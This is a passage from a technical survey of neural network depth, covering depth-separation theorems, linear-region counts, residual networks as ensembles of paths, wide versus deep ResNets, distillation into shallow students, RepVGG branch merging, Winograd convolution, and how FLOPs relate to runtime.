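Sharing weights also limits the shallow version more than the deep one. If the shallow version applies the same weights to every patch and then multiplies all the results, shuffling the patches cannot change its output. The deep version can share weights and still respond to how the patches are arranged.

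The result only partly carries over to ordinary image networks, which use ReLUs and max or average pooling. *Convolutional Rectifier Networks as Generalized Tensor Decompositions* (2016) shows that some functions computed by deep ReLU convolutional networks still require exponentially large shallow networks. But the exceptions no longer have probability zero, so for a nonzero share of weight settings, a shallow network of modest size can match the deep one.

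### Theorems from 2026

For ten years after Telgarsky's and Eldan and Shamir's results, nobody had proved an exponential gap in width between, for example, ReLU networks of depth 4 and depth 5. In *Every Layer Counts*, Safran (2026) proved such a gap for every pair of neighbouring depths. For each $k \ge 2$ and each number of inputs $d \ge 2$, there is a function that a network of depth $k+1$ computes with width at most a constant times $d^4$. Any network of depth $k$ with width up to $2^d/(2d(k-1))$ approximates that function with a mean squared error of at least 1/24. With 100 inputs and $k = 4$, the shallower network would need a width above $2 \times 10^{27}$ to get a lower error.

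The proof places $2^d$ tiny copies of a function that is already hard for networks one layer shallower, so that no flat surface cuts through more than $d$ of them. Each ReLU in the first layer switches on or off along one flat surface, so $w$ units switch inside at most $wd$ copies. On all the other copies the first layer is linear and merges into the second, which leaves a network one layer shallower, and the argument repeats.

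Safran's construction also has exponential scales. Its inputs lie at a distance from the origin that grows exponentially with $d^3$, and shrinking them to an ordinary range would make the function exponentially steep. Avoiding this may be very hard, because Vardi and Shamir had shown in *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* (2020) that proving such gaps for well-behaved functions, from depth 4 upwards, would settle old open problems about circuits. Safran does prove a gap between depths 3 and 4 with moderate slopes on an ordinary cube of inputs, but it covers only networks that match the function exactly.

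In *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, Krishnan and Mossel (2026) proved a trade-off between depth and width for inputs that are each 0 or 1. A network of constant width and depth $n+1$ can compute certain functions of $n$ inputs, but any network of depth $r$ and width $w$ that computes them must have $w^r$ at least proportional to $2^n$. Ignoring the constant, a network of depth 10 with 100 inputs needs a width of about 1,000. However, a small circuit of constant depth can compute the output rounded to exponentially fine precision, so this gap also exists only when the output must be exact.

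Other recent results have lowered the depth known to be enough for some functions. The maximum of two numbers takes one hidden layer, since $\max(s,t) = t + \mathrm{ReLU}(s-t)$. Comparing numbers in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, finds the maximum of 12 numbers in four hidden layers. But two hidden layers are enough for up to 12 numbers, as Myrisiotis (2026) recounts in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*. This disproves a conjecture that no network could use fewer layers than the tournament. Using fewer layers can still require more units. The bound in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (2026) implies that the number of units in a network with two hidden layers must grow at least as fast as the square of the number of inputs.

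### How many regions networks really have

All of these constructions choose the weights by hand. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, studied random weights instead. They counted activation regions, the sets of inputs on which the same units are on, of which there are always at least as many as linear regions. They proved that the average number per unit volume is at most

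$$\frac{(T \cdot \text{number of units})^{n_0}}{n_0!},$$

where $T$ is a constant that depends on the sizes of the gradients and the spread of the biases. The number of layers does not appear in the formula.

Hanin and Rolnick's experiments include a network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units each. By Montúfar and colleagues' formula, some choice of weights gives this network at least 34.7 million linear regions. At initialisation it had about 4,600, close to the maximum of 4,657 for a single hidden layer of 96 units. Hanin and Rolnick then trained it to memorise random labels for random points, a task on which more regions should help, but the count rose by no more than a small constant factor at any learning rate they tried.

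*The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) estimates that networks of width 128 have 4,399 linear regions at depth 2 and 7,063 at depth 4, while the theoretical upper bound rises from 66 million to 4.4 × 10¹⁵.

To produce many linear regions, a unit must cross its threshold repeatedly as the input changes. The sawtooth does this with weights that double the slope at every layer and place every fold exactly. Montúfar and colleagues note that small enough changes to the weights preserve all the regions, but those changes may have to be tiny. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a sawtooth-like network removed most of its regions.

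The theorem assumes that no two connections share a weight, so it does not cover convolutional networks. Hanin and Rolnick expect a similar result for them but have not checked the details. The theorem also does not guarantee that gradients stay moderate during training, so the evidence for trained networks comes from experiments on small fully connected ones. Two networks with the same number of regions can compute very different functions, so depth may still matter in ways that region counts don't measure. Hanin and Rolnick suggest that the main use of depth may be to make training easier.

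### Functions that need depth can be hard to learn

*Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) uses fractals to test how a function's need for depth relates to whether a network can learn it. One fractal starts as a single square, and each level replaces every square with four smaller squares inside it. The network must tell whether a point lies in the squares that remain. A deep network can do this by folding the four copies of the pattern onto each other, one level at a time. For five levels, width 40 and depth 11 are enough. At a fixed depth, the width must grow exponentially with the number of levels.

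Whether training works depends on where the points outside the fractal lie. If most of them lie in the large gaps left by the first steps, a shallow network does well. If most lie in the finest gaps, shallow networks do badly, but gradient descent on a deep network is also likely to fail. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured that gradient descent on deep networks generally fails when shallow networks do badly. In *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021), Malach, Yehudai and colleagues proved that gradient descent on a deep network can learn a function only if shallow networks can approximate it at least weakly.

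Telgarsky's sawtooth fails this condition, as *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* (2021) notes. Its teeth are so narrow that all slowly varying functions fit it about equally badly. Small changes to the weights of an untrained network therefore barely affect the error, which gives gradient descent almost no guidance.

Depth helps networks learn some functions. In experiments in the same paper, networks of depth 3 were better at learning whether a point lies inside a ball than networks of depth 2 with many more weights. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) proves an advantage for networks whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input size. Its target functions build complicated terms from simpler ones, so training can proceed in stages. However, the proof trains the network one layer at a time, and people don't train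 image networks that way.

### Why the theorems do not rank real architectures

A separation theorem shows that some deep network can compute one function that no shallow network below a certain size can. It does not show that the deep network can compute every function those shallow networks can. For example, a network with three inputs and two units in its first hidden layer cannot compute $|x_1| + |x_2| + |x_3|$, however many layers follow, because two numbers cannot preserve all three inputs. A network with one hidden layer of six units can compute it exactly.

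ResNet-152 and ConvNeXt-B differ in width, kernel size, grouping and normalisation as well as depth, and none of these theorems accounts for those other differences. The functions in the proofs oscillate extremely fast or are defined on specially chosen inputs, and nobody has shown that recognising objects in photographs requires similar functions. A layer count therefore cannot show which of the two networks can represent more functions, let alone more useful ones.

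The theorems show that depth and parameter count measure different things. No setting of the 3,001-parameter shallow network's weights computes the sawtooth that the 61-parameter deep network computes, so no training method could make it do so. Safran's theorem extends this to every fixed depth, where replacing a missing layer can require exponentially many units.

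## How trained networks use their depth

The proofs about depth set every weight by hand, but a trained network has only the weights that gradient descent finds. Kaiming He and colleagues saw the effect of this difference in 2015 when they trained plain convolutional networks, which have no shortcuts, on CIFAR-10. Their 56-layer network had higher *training* error than their 20-layer network, as well as higher test error. With 110 layers, the error stayed above 60%.

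### Why deeper plain networks trained worse

The 56-layer CIFAR-10 network could match the 20-layer one if its extra layers copied their input, as with the 18- and 34-layer plain networks on ImageNet. Both CIFAR-10 networks have three stages with 16, 32 and 64 channels, and the deeper one has 12 extra layers in each stage. An extra layer copies its input if each kernel has a 1 at its centre for the matching input channel and zeros everywhere else. The ReLU after it changes nothing, because the previous ReLU has already removed the negative numbers, and the learned scale and shift can cancel the batch normalisation. Training did not produce these weights or any others that performed as well.

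Overfitting cannot explain why deeper plain networks perform worse, because their training error is higher too. Kaiming He and colleagues think vanishing gradients are an unlikely cause, since the gradients in their plain networks had healthy norms. Training for three times as long did not remove the problem. They conjectured that deep plain networks converge exponentially slowly, but left the reason open.

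*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) describes one possible reason deep networks are hard to train. As a plain ReLU network gets deeper, its gradients look more and more like white noise, so the gradient for one input gives little information about the gradient for a slightly different one. A weight change that helps with one image then has a nearly random effect on a similar image. Gradients shatter in this way much less in residual networks, but when the paper appeared, it was still unclear how much shattering matters for training.

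Shortcuts make it easy for a layer to pass its input on almost unchanged. To copy its input, a plain layer in the first stage must set 16 of its 2,304 weights to one and the rest to zero. A residual block copies its input when all its weights are zero, and almost copies it when they are small. He and colleagues found that layers in residual networks generally had smaller outputs than layers in plain networks, and that the outputs shrank further as the residual networks got deeper.

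The table gives their residual networks on CIFAR-10. The multiply-adds follow from the layer formulas.

| Layers | Parameters (millions) | Multiply-adds (billions) | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 8.75 |
| 32 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 7.51 |
| 44 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 7.17 |
| 56 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 6.97 |
| 110 | 1.7 | 0.25 | 6.43 |
| 1202 | 19.4 | 2.83 | 7.93 |

The 110-layer result is the best of five runs, which averaged 6.61% test error. The 1202-layer network reached a training error below 0.1%, so optimisation was no longer the obstacle, but it did worse on test images than the 110-layer network. Kaiming He and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since 19.4 million parameters may be too many for 50,000 small training images.

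With shortcuts, training loss can still rise with depth, but by less. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) compared simplified plain and residual networks, training each ten times. Going from 32 to 44 layers raised the training loss from 0.13 to 0.46 in the plain networks and from 0.055 to 0.083 in the residual ones. The 44-layer plain networks needed a learning rate a tenth of the others', which may account for part of their larger increase.

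### Counting paths

A residual network has many routes from input to output, because the signal can go through each block or around it. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, write this out for three blocks. If $f_i$ is what block $i$ computes and $y_0$ is the input, the output is

$$y_3 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0+f_1(y_0)\big) + f_3\big(y_0+f_1(y_0)+f_2(y_0+f_1(y_0))\big).$$

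Three blocks give $2^3 = 8$ paths. One path skips every block, three go through a single block, three go through two blocks, and one goes through all three.

The number of paths that go through exactly $k$ of $n$ blocks is $\binom{n}{k}$, so their share of all paths is

$$\binom{n}{k}\Big/2^n .$$

Each path in a residual network either goes through or skips each of the $n$ blocks, so the number of blocks on a path follows a binomial distribution with mean $n/2$. A 110-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 has 54 two-layer blocks, and therefore about $1.8 \times 10^{16}$ paths. The average path goes through 27 blocks, more than 95% go through between 19 and 35, and only one has the full nominal depth.

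How much each path contributes depends on the blocks. Suppose each of three blocks multiplies its input by 0.1. The network then multiplies its input by $1.1^3 = 1.331$. The path that skips every block contributes 1 of this, the three one-block paths together contribute 0.3, the three two-block paths together contribute 0.03, and the path through all three blocks contributes 0.001.

### Deleting layers and measuring gradients

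Veit and colleagues trained a 110-layer residual network, then removed one block at a time while keeping its shortcut. Removing a block that shrinks the feature maps raised the error modestly, and removing any other block made no noticeable difference. A 200-layer residual network on ImageNet gave similar results. In a 15-layer VGG-style network, removing any single layer reduced accuracy to chance, because that network has only one path, whereas deleting a block from a residual network leaves half of its paths intact.

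The error rose smoothly as Veit and colleagues removed more blocks. With ten blocks removed, about one path in a thousand survived, and the error was around 20%, compared with about 6% for the intact network. With twenty removed, performance fell severely. Deletion mostly destroys long paths. After ten deletions, the share of paths of length $x$ that survive is $\binom{44}{x}/\binom{54}{x}$, which is 10% for paths through 10 blocks but only 0.035% for paths through 27. The error also rose smoothly as they swapped more blocks within the trained network.

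An ensemble averages the predictions of separately trained networks, and it also loses accuracy gradually as networks are removed. Veit and colleagues therefore argue that a residual network behaves like an ensemble of shallower networks.

They also measured how much gradient reaches the first layer through paths of each length. They fed a batch of images forward through a trained 54-block network, then sent the gradient back through $k$ randomly chosen blocks and around all the others, repeating this 1,000 times for each length. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with $k$. They then multiplied its average size by the number of paths of each length to get the total for that length. Almost all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths.

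A simple model reproduces these numbers. If each block passes on a fraction $r$ of the gradient, paths of length $k$ contribute in proportion to $\binom{n}{k} r^k$. The contributions again follow a binomial distribution, but with mean $nr/(1+r)$ instead of $n/2$. With $n = 54$ and $r = \tfrac14$, the mean is 10.8 blocks, and paths through 5 to 17 blocks supply 97% of the gradient.

The effective depth of a network is the length of the paths that carry most of the gradient during training. In one residual network with a nominal depth of 110 layers, these paths are 5 to 17 blocks long, or 10 to 34 layers. Effective depth depends on the trained weights, so it can't be determined from the architecture alone, as nominal depth can.

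Veit and colleagues then tested whether training needs the long paths. They trained the 54-block network again but used only 23 randomly chosen blocks for each batch, which centres the path lengths on 11.5 blocks. The error was 5.96%, against 6.10% for ordinary training, a difference that is not statistically significant. All 54 blocks were still trained across different batches, so the result does not mean that a network with only 23 blocks would do as well. The 56-layer network of He and colleagues, which has 27 blocks, had an error of 6.97%, half a point higher than their 110-layer network.

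### Objections to the ensemble reading

The paths are not separate networks. In the formula for $y_3$, block 3 applies a nonlinear function to a sum, and the result does not split into one term per path. A network's tolerance to deletion also depends on its weights. For inputs between 0 and 1, a residual block with

$$\mathcal{F}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)$$

outputs exactly the tent function from Telgarsky's construction, so ten such blocks compute the sawtooth with 1,024 pieces. Deleting any one of them leaves 512 pieces and a wrong output almost everywhere. This network has as many paths as any other residual network with ten blocks, but it does not behave like an ensemble at all. The shortcuts alone therefore cannot explain the deletion results, which also depend on the weights that training finds.

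Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, object that the ensemble interpretation doesn't explain how a layer can still work when its input changes. They propose that all the blocks within a stage estimate the same features, with each block refining the estimate. Removing one block then gives the next a slightly rougher version of its usual input. They point out that Veit and colleagues shuffled blocks only within stages, where this account predicts little harm.

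If Greff and colleagues are right, the average difference between the features after each block and the stage's final features should be about zero. They tested this in ResNet-50 with 5,000 ImageNet validation images. The average difference was close to zero in the first three of the four stages, and the spread of the differences shrank from block to block. In the last stage, the early blocks seemed to underestimate the final values. On Greff and colleagues' account, ResNet-50 moves to a new level of representation only when it changes stage, so its 50 layers form about four levels.

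Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, found both kinds of behaviour. If $h$ is the input to a block and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss, then for small changes

$$\mathcal{L}(h + \mathcal{F}(h)) \approx \mathcal{L}(h) + \mathcal{F}(h)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h},$$

so a block lowers the loss when its output points against the gradient. In four residual networks on CIFAR-10, the outputs did point that way, most clearly in the later blocks. Many of the images that the last blocks corrected were borderline cases, where a change of less than 10% in probability would flip the prediction.

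Early blocks can matter much more than later ones. Jastrzębski and colleagues built a network of ten blocks that all have the same grid size and 100 channels. The first block changed the features drastically, and removing it was catastrophic for performance. In the original 110-layer design, no single block's removal was catastrophic, apparently because the layers between stages make much of that change to the features.

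*The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) argues that the ensemble also changes during training, and that this lets very deep residual networks train easily while keeping the advantage of depth. A measurement on a finished network, like the one for gradients by path length, would miss such a change.

### Wide networks against thin, deep ones

If a residual network relies mostly on its short paths, a network with fewer, larger blocks might do as well as a very deep one. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) tested this by placing several residual functions side by side in each block. A 14-layer network with ten functions per block had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, about the same as a 110-layer network with the same number of parameters. With 8 layers and 23 functions per block, the error rose to 7.37%, so larger blocks can replace depth only up to a point.

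Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Wide Residual Networks*, instead gave each layer more channels. In names like WRN-40-4, the 4 is the factor by which they widened the layers and the 40 is the number of convolutions. Three of those convolutions are on shortcuts, so the longest path has 38 layers, counting the final fully connected layer. The table compares their networks with a thin one of 1001 layers. They do not report operation counts, so the multiply-adds again come from the layer formulas.

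| Network | Depth | Parameters (millions) | Multiply-adds (billions) | CIFAR-10 error (%) | CIFAR-100 error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-1001 | 1001 | 10.2 | 1.5 | 4.92 | 22.71 |
| WRN-40-4 | 38 | 8.9 | 1.3 | 4.53 | 21.18 |
| WRN-16-8 | 14 | 11.0 | 1.5 | 4.27 | 20.43 |
| WRN-28-10 | 26 | 36.5 | 5.2 | 4.00 | 19.25 |

ResNet-1001 and WRN-16-8 have nearly the same number of parameters and multiply-adds. ResNet-1001 has about 63 times as many layers but is less accurate on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Training it with a smaller batch size lowered its CIFAR-10 error to 4.64%, which is still higher than WRN-16-8's.

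Depth still helped the wide networks up to a point. In a separate set of experiments, going from WRN-16 to WRN-28 with layers ten times the original width cut the CIFAR-10 error from 4.56% to 4.17%. But WRN-40 did worse than WRN-22 when the layers were eight times the original width.

On ImageNet, WRN-50-2, which doubles the width of the 3 × 3 layers in ResNet-50, has a top-1 error of 21.9% with 68.9 million parameters and 11.4 billion multiply-adds. ResNet-152, which is three times as deep, has slightly fewer parameters and needs about the same arithmetic, but is no more accurate, with an error of 22.16%. Widening was less effective when the starting network was shallower. An 18-layer ResNet needed three times its usual width, and 101.8 million parameters, to reach an error of 24.06%, about the same as ResNet-50, which has a quarter as many parameters. Zagoruyko and Komodakis suggest that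 either the bottleneck design suits ImageNet better or the harder task needs more layers.

### Twelve layers on ImageNet

Goyal, Bochkovskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Non-deep Networks*, reduced depth much further with the 12-layer ParNet. After a few shared layers, three parallel streams process the image at different resolutions, and the network joins their outputs near the end. With so few layers, each output depends on a limited patch of the image, so every block in the streams also has a squeeze-and-excitation unit, reduced to one fully connected layer. The unit runs alongside the convolutions, so it adds no depth.

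Goyal and colleagues retrained ResNets with their own recipe for comparison. They count two FLOPs per multiply-add, so the table halves their figures.

| Network | Depth | Parameters (millions) | Multiply-adds (billions) | Top-1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 34 | 21.8 | 3.7 | 74.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 25.6 | 4.1 | 77.5 |
| ParNet-L | 12 | 54.9 | 13.4 | 77.7 |
| ParNet-XL | 12 | 85.0 | 20.8 | 78.6 |

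ParNet-L matches ResNet-50's accuracy with about a quarter of the layers, so that accuracy doesn't require ResNet-50's depth. But ParNet-L needs twice the parameters and more than three times the FLOPs. The larger ParNet-XL is about a percentage point less accurate than a retrained ResNet-101, which reached 79.6% with about half the parameters.

The 12-layer ParNet-XL reached the paper's headline accuracy of 80.7% partly through changes to training and testing. Longer training raised its accuracy from 78.55% to 78.97%, using images 320 pixels wide raised it to 80.32%, and averaging predictions over ten crops of each image raised it to 80.72%. The larger images double the multiply-adds to about 42 billion, and using ten crops raises the total to more than 400 billion per prediction.

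The parallel streams helped only a little. The medium-sized ParNet, which has three streams, reached 76.6% accuracy, while a single-stream version with the same depth and number of parameters reached 75.8%. A widened 12-layer ResNet reached 73.5% with slightly more parameters.

### Shallow networks trained to imitate deep ones

A shallow network can do badly because it cannot represent a good function or because training does not find one. Ba and Caruana (2013), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, separated these two causes using a form of what researchers now call distillation. They trained an accurate teacher network, then trained a shallow student to reproduce the teacher's scores on many examples instead of the original labels. The scores carry information that labels lack, such as how much a dog in an image resembles a cat.

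Their clearest results come from TIMIT, a speech dataset for phoneme recognition. All three networks in the table are fully connected and have about 12 million parameters, so each needs about 12 million multiply-adds per input.

| Hidden layers | Trained on | Phoneme error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original labels | 23.1 |
| 3 | Original labels | 21.9 |
| 1 | Scores from nine convolutional networks | 21.6 |

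When trained to imitate a teacher network, a network with one hidden layer did slightly better than a network with three hidden layers trained without a teacher. A shallow network of this size could therefore represent a function as good as the deeper network's, but ordinary training had not found it. An imitator with one hidden layer and about 180 million parameters reached 20.0% error, close to the 19.5% of a single deep convolutional network with 13 million parameters.

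Images were harder, and on CIFAR-10 Ba and Caruana had to give the student one convolutional layer and about 70 million parameters. Imitation cut its error from 21.8% to 14.2%, but one of its teachers alone, with three convolutional layers, had an error of 12.0%. The student needs few operations for its size, roughly 80 million multiply-adds, because nearly all its weights are in fully connected layers. Ba and Caruana list about 35,000 parameters for the teacher. That cannot be right, because a single layer with 128 input and 128 output channels has 147,456 weights even with 3 × 3 kernels. A later paper gives the teacher 2.1 million parameters.

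That paper is *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (Urban, Geras and colleagues, 2016), which concludes that they do. Urban and colleagues used a stronger teacher, an ensemble of 16 networks with eight convolutional layers each, which reached 93.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They ran an automated search over layer widths and training settings for every kind of student, to make it less likely that poor results were due to poor tuning. The table gives the students' accuracy in percent, by number of parameters. The row without convolutions shows the best of five depths.

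| Convolutional layers | 1 million | 3.16 million | 10 million | 31.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.8 | 71.0 | 73.4 | 74.3 |
| 1 | 84.5 | 86.3 | 87.3 | 87.7 |
| 2 | 87.9 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.3 |
| 3 | 90.7 | 91.6 | 91.9 | 92.3 |
| 4 | 91.3 | 91.8 | 92.6 | 92.6 |

The smallest student with two convolutional layers beat the largest with one, which has more than 30 times as many parameters, but most of the benefit came from the first few layers. A student with four convolutional layers nearly matched the best single teacher, which has eight convolutional layers, 5.3 million parameters and 92.8% accuracy. That teacher needs 0.17 billion multiply-adds by the layer formulas. The second-best teacher was within 0.01 percentage points of its accuracy, with less than half the parameters but 40% more multiply-adds. Urban and colleagues do not report operation counts or final widths for the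 students, so it is unclear from the table whether students with equal parameters also used equal numbers of multiply-adds.

A successful imitation proves that the shallow architecture can represent the function. Failure is weaker evidence, because better weights might exist for the one-layer student that neither the search nor training on the teacher's scores found. But the gap was large and appeared at every size, so if such weights exist, this kind of training does not find them.

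### Do wide and deep networks learn the same things?

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, trained residual networks that differ only in width and depth. On CIFAR-100, width again helped more than depth. Going from 32 to 110 layers raised accuracy from 71.2% to 74.0%, and 164 layers gave 73.9%. A 14-layer network with four times the width reached 77.0%. By the layer formulas, this network and the 164-layer one each have about 2.7 million parameters and need about 0.4 billion multiply-adds.

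To compare what layers compute, Nguyen and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA). For one layer, let $K_{ij}$ measure how similar images $i$ and $j$ look in that layer's outputs, after subtracting averages. Let $L_{ij}$ be the same for another layer, which may belong to a different network. In its simplest form,

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}} .$$

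The value is 1 when both layers group the images in the same way and near 0 when their groupings are unrelated. It does not depend on the order or number of channels, so it can be used to compare a wide layer with a narrow one.

As the networks got wider or deeper, a long run of consecutive layers developed nearly identical representations, a pattern Nguyen and colleagues call the block structure. In these layers, most of the variation between images lies along a single direction, which each layer passes on to the next. Simple classifiers attached to each layer were only slightly more accurate at the end of the run than at the start. Removing residual blocks from the middle stage of such networks barely changed the test accuracy, which fits the deletion experiments of Veit and colleagues.

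The block structure depends on the data as well as the architecture. When Nguyen and colleagues trained on only part of the images, it appeared in smaller networks than it did with the full set. The share of its depth that a network barely uses therefore depends on the network's size relative to its task, which a layer count does not measure.

Across networks without the block structure, layers at the same relative depth had similar representations, even when one network was wide and the other deep. For example, a layer halfway through a shallow network resembled a layer halfway through a deeper one. Layers inside the block structure had different representations in every network, even when the networks had the same architecture and different starting weights.

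Wide and deep networks with nearly equal accuracy made different mistakes. On CIFAR-10, 200 networks with 62 layers averaged 94.09% accuracy, and 200 networks with 14 layers and twice the width averaged 94.08%. Accuracy on individual images differed far more between the two designs than between two groups of networks of the same design.

Nguyen and colleagues trained ImageNet versions of ResNet-50 in which they changed only the third stage, either deepening it from 6 blocks to 17 or making it 2.8 times as wide. The deeper networks averaged 78.00% accuracy and the wider ones 77.97%, but their accuracy differed significantly on 419 of the 1000 categories, where chance would produce about 50. The wider networks were more accurate on structures and landscapes (74.9% to 74.6%), and the deeper ones on consumer goods (72.4% to 72.1%). Both had 81.6% on the 118 dog categories. The differences are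 small, and the categories account for only 11% of the variation in which images the two designs got right.

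## FLOPs, the function computed and the time it takes

Two networks with nearly equal accuracy can compute different functions, as the wide and deep ResNets did. Networks can also differ in parameter count and FLOPs yet compute exactly the same function. FLOPs measure the work in one way of computing a function, and the time that work takes depends on many other factors.

### Merging three branches into one kernel

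*RepVGG* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes networks that change their architecture after training. During training, each block sends its input through a 3 × 3 convolution, a 1 × 1 convolution and an identity branch. Each branch has its own batch normalisation, and the block adds the results. After training, simple algebra turns the block into a single 3 × 3 convolution with the same output.

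The first step removes the batch normalisation, which at test time is a fixed multiplication and shift. With stored mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$, a weight $w$ becomes $w\gamma/\sigma$ and the branch gains a bias of $\beta - \mu\gamma/\sigma$. For example, a 1 × 1 kernel with weight 6, $\mu = 2$, $\sigma = 4$, $\gamma = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ becomes a weight of 3 with a bias of 0.

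The second step adds the kernels. A 1 × 1 kernel is a 3 × 3 kernel with zeros around its centre, and the identity is a 1 × 1 kernel with weight 1. With one channel, and an identity branch whose normalisation changes nothing, the sum might be

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\2&0&-2\\1&0&-1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&3&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\2&4&-2\\1&0&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

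On a patch with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9, the three branches give −8, 15 and 5, which add up to 12. The merged kernel gives 12 directly.

In a block with 64 input and 64 output channels, the merge cuts the weights from 40,960 to 36,864. On a 56 × 56 grid, the multiply-adds fall from 128 million to 116 million. The number of paths from input to output falls far more. For ten such blocks, it drops from $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ during training to one after the merge.

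The two versions of the architecture also have the same representational power, because a block can reproduce any single 3 × 3 convolution by switching off its other two branches. The branches matter for training. Ding and colleagues mention an earlier plain network with 147 million parameters that reached 74.6% accuracy, two percentage points below a ResNet-101 with 45 million. Their own models, trained with branches and deployed without them, exceeded 80%. The object detector in *VajraV1* (2025) still merges 3 × 3 and 1 × 1 branches in the same way.

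### Fewer multiplications for the same output

The number of operations depends on the algorithm, even for a fixed set of weights. *Fast Algorithms for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Lavin and Gray, 2015) adapted a method of Winograd's that replaces some multiplications with additions.

Take the inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and a one-dimensional kernel with weights 1, 2, 3. The kernel fits in two positions, and its outputs are $1 + 4 + 9 = 14$ and $2 + 6 + 12 = 20$, which takes six multiplications. Winograd's method needs four:

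$$m_1 = (1-3)\cdot 1 = -2,\qquad m_2 = (2+3)\cdot\tfrac{1+2+3}{2} = 15,$$
$$m_3 = (3-2)\cdot\tfrac{1-2+3}{2} = 1,\qquad m_4 = (2-4)\cdot 3 = -6.$$

The outputs are $m_1 + m_2 + m_3 = 14$ and $m_2 - m_3 - m_4 = 20$. The fractions contain only weights, so a program can calculate them once and reuse them at every position.

In two dimensions, a 3 × 3 kernel needs 16 multiplications instead of 36 to produce a 2 × 2 tile of outputs, and 36 instead of 144 to produce a 4 × 4 tile. The extra additions add little work in a wide layer, because the program transforms each input and output channel once, not once for every pair of channels. With 64 input and 64 output channels, each 2 × 2 tile needs 65,536 multiply-adds instead of 147,456, plus 3,584 additions. Using the 2 × 2 version for all 13 convolutions in VGG-16 would cut their multiplications from 15.3 billion to 6.8 billion, although model tables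 would still list 15.47 billion operations.

The method works only with a stride of 1. Larger tiles also need more additions and reduce numerical accuracy, though Lavin and Gray note that convolutional networks need surprisingly little precision.

Ding and colleagues measured the effect on an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti graphics processor, whose library uses Winograd's method for many 3 × 3 layers. Each layer in the table has 2048 input and 2048 output channels on a 56 × 56 grid and processes 32 inputs at a time.

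| Kernel | Multiply-adds (billions) | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 421 | 84.5 |
| 3 × 3 | 3,788 | 198.8 |
| 5 × 5 | 10,523 | 2,092.5 |
| 7 × 7 | 20,624 | 4,394.3 |

The 3 × 3 layer needs nine times the arithmetic of the 1 × 1 layer but takes only 2.4 times as long. Going from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 raises the arithmetic by a factor of 2.8 and the time by a factor of 10.5.

### More pixels, same weights

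Raising the resolution adds operations but no weights, and it can raise accuracy. Wightman and colleagues tested a ResNet-152 on images 224 and 256 pixels wide. The larger images take about 31% more multiply-adds, and accuracy rose from 82.4% to 82.7%.

In a vision transformer, the number of parameters can even rise while the number of operations falls. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) compared versions of ViT-B that cut a 224-pixel image into patches of different sizes, running them on 64 of Google's TPU-V3 chips.

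| Model | Patch width (pixels) | Parameters (millions) | Multiply-adds (billions) | Time per image (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/8 | 8 | 86.5 | 78.54 | 7.17 |
| ViT-B/16 | 16 | 86.6 | 17.63 | 1.30 |
| ViT-B/32 | 32 | 88.2 | 4.42 | 0.39 |
| ViT-B/64 | 64 | 95.3 | 0.93 | 0.11 |

Larger patches need more weights in the layer that reads them, 9.4 million for ViT-B/64 against 0.15 million for ViT-B/8, but they leave far fewer patches for the rest of the network to process. ViT-B/64 has the most parameters of the four and runs 65 times as fast as ViT-B/8. Here the operation count is a good guide to time, but the parameter count is misleading.

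### From operations to seconds

Two common measures of speed are throughput, the number of images a machine processes per second, and latency, the time between sending in a batch and getting the results. In Dehghani and colleagues' example, a machine that processes a batch of 100 images in one second has a throughput of 100 images per second and a latency of one second.

Wightman and colleagues measured the throughput of many networks on one Nvidia V100, using batches of 128 images at each network's usual test size.

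| Network | Image width (pixels) | Parameters (millions) | Multiply-adds (billions) | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 224 | 11.7 | 1.8 | 7,961 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 300 | 12.0 | 1.8 | 1,082 |
| ResNet-34 | 224 | 21.8 | 3.7 | 4,863 |
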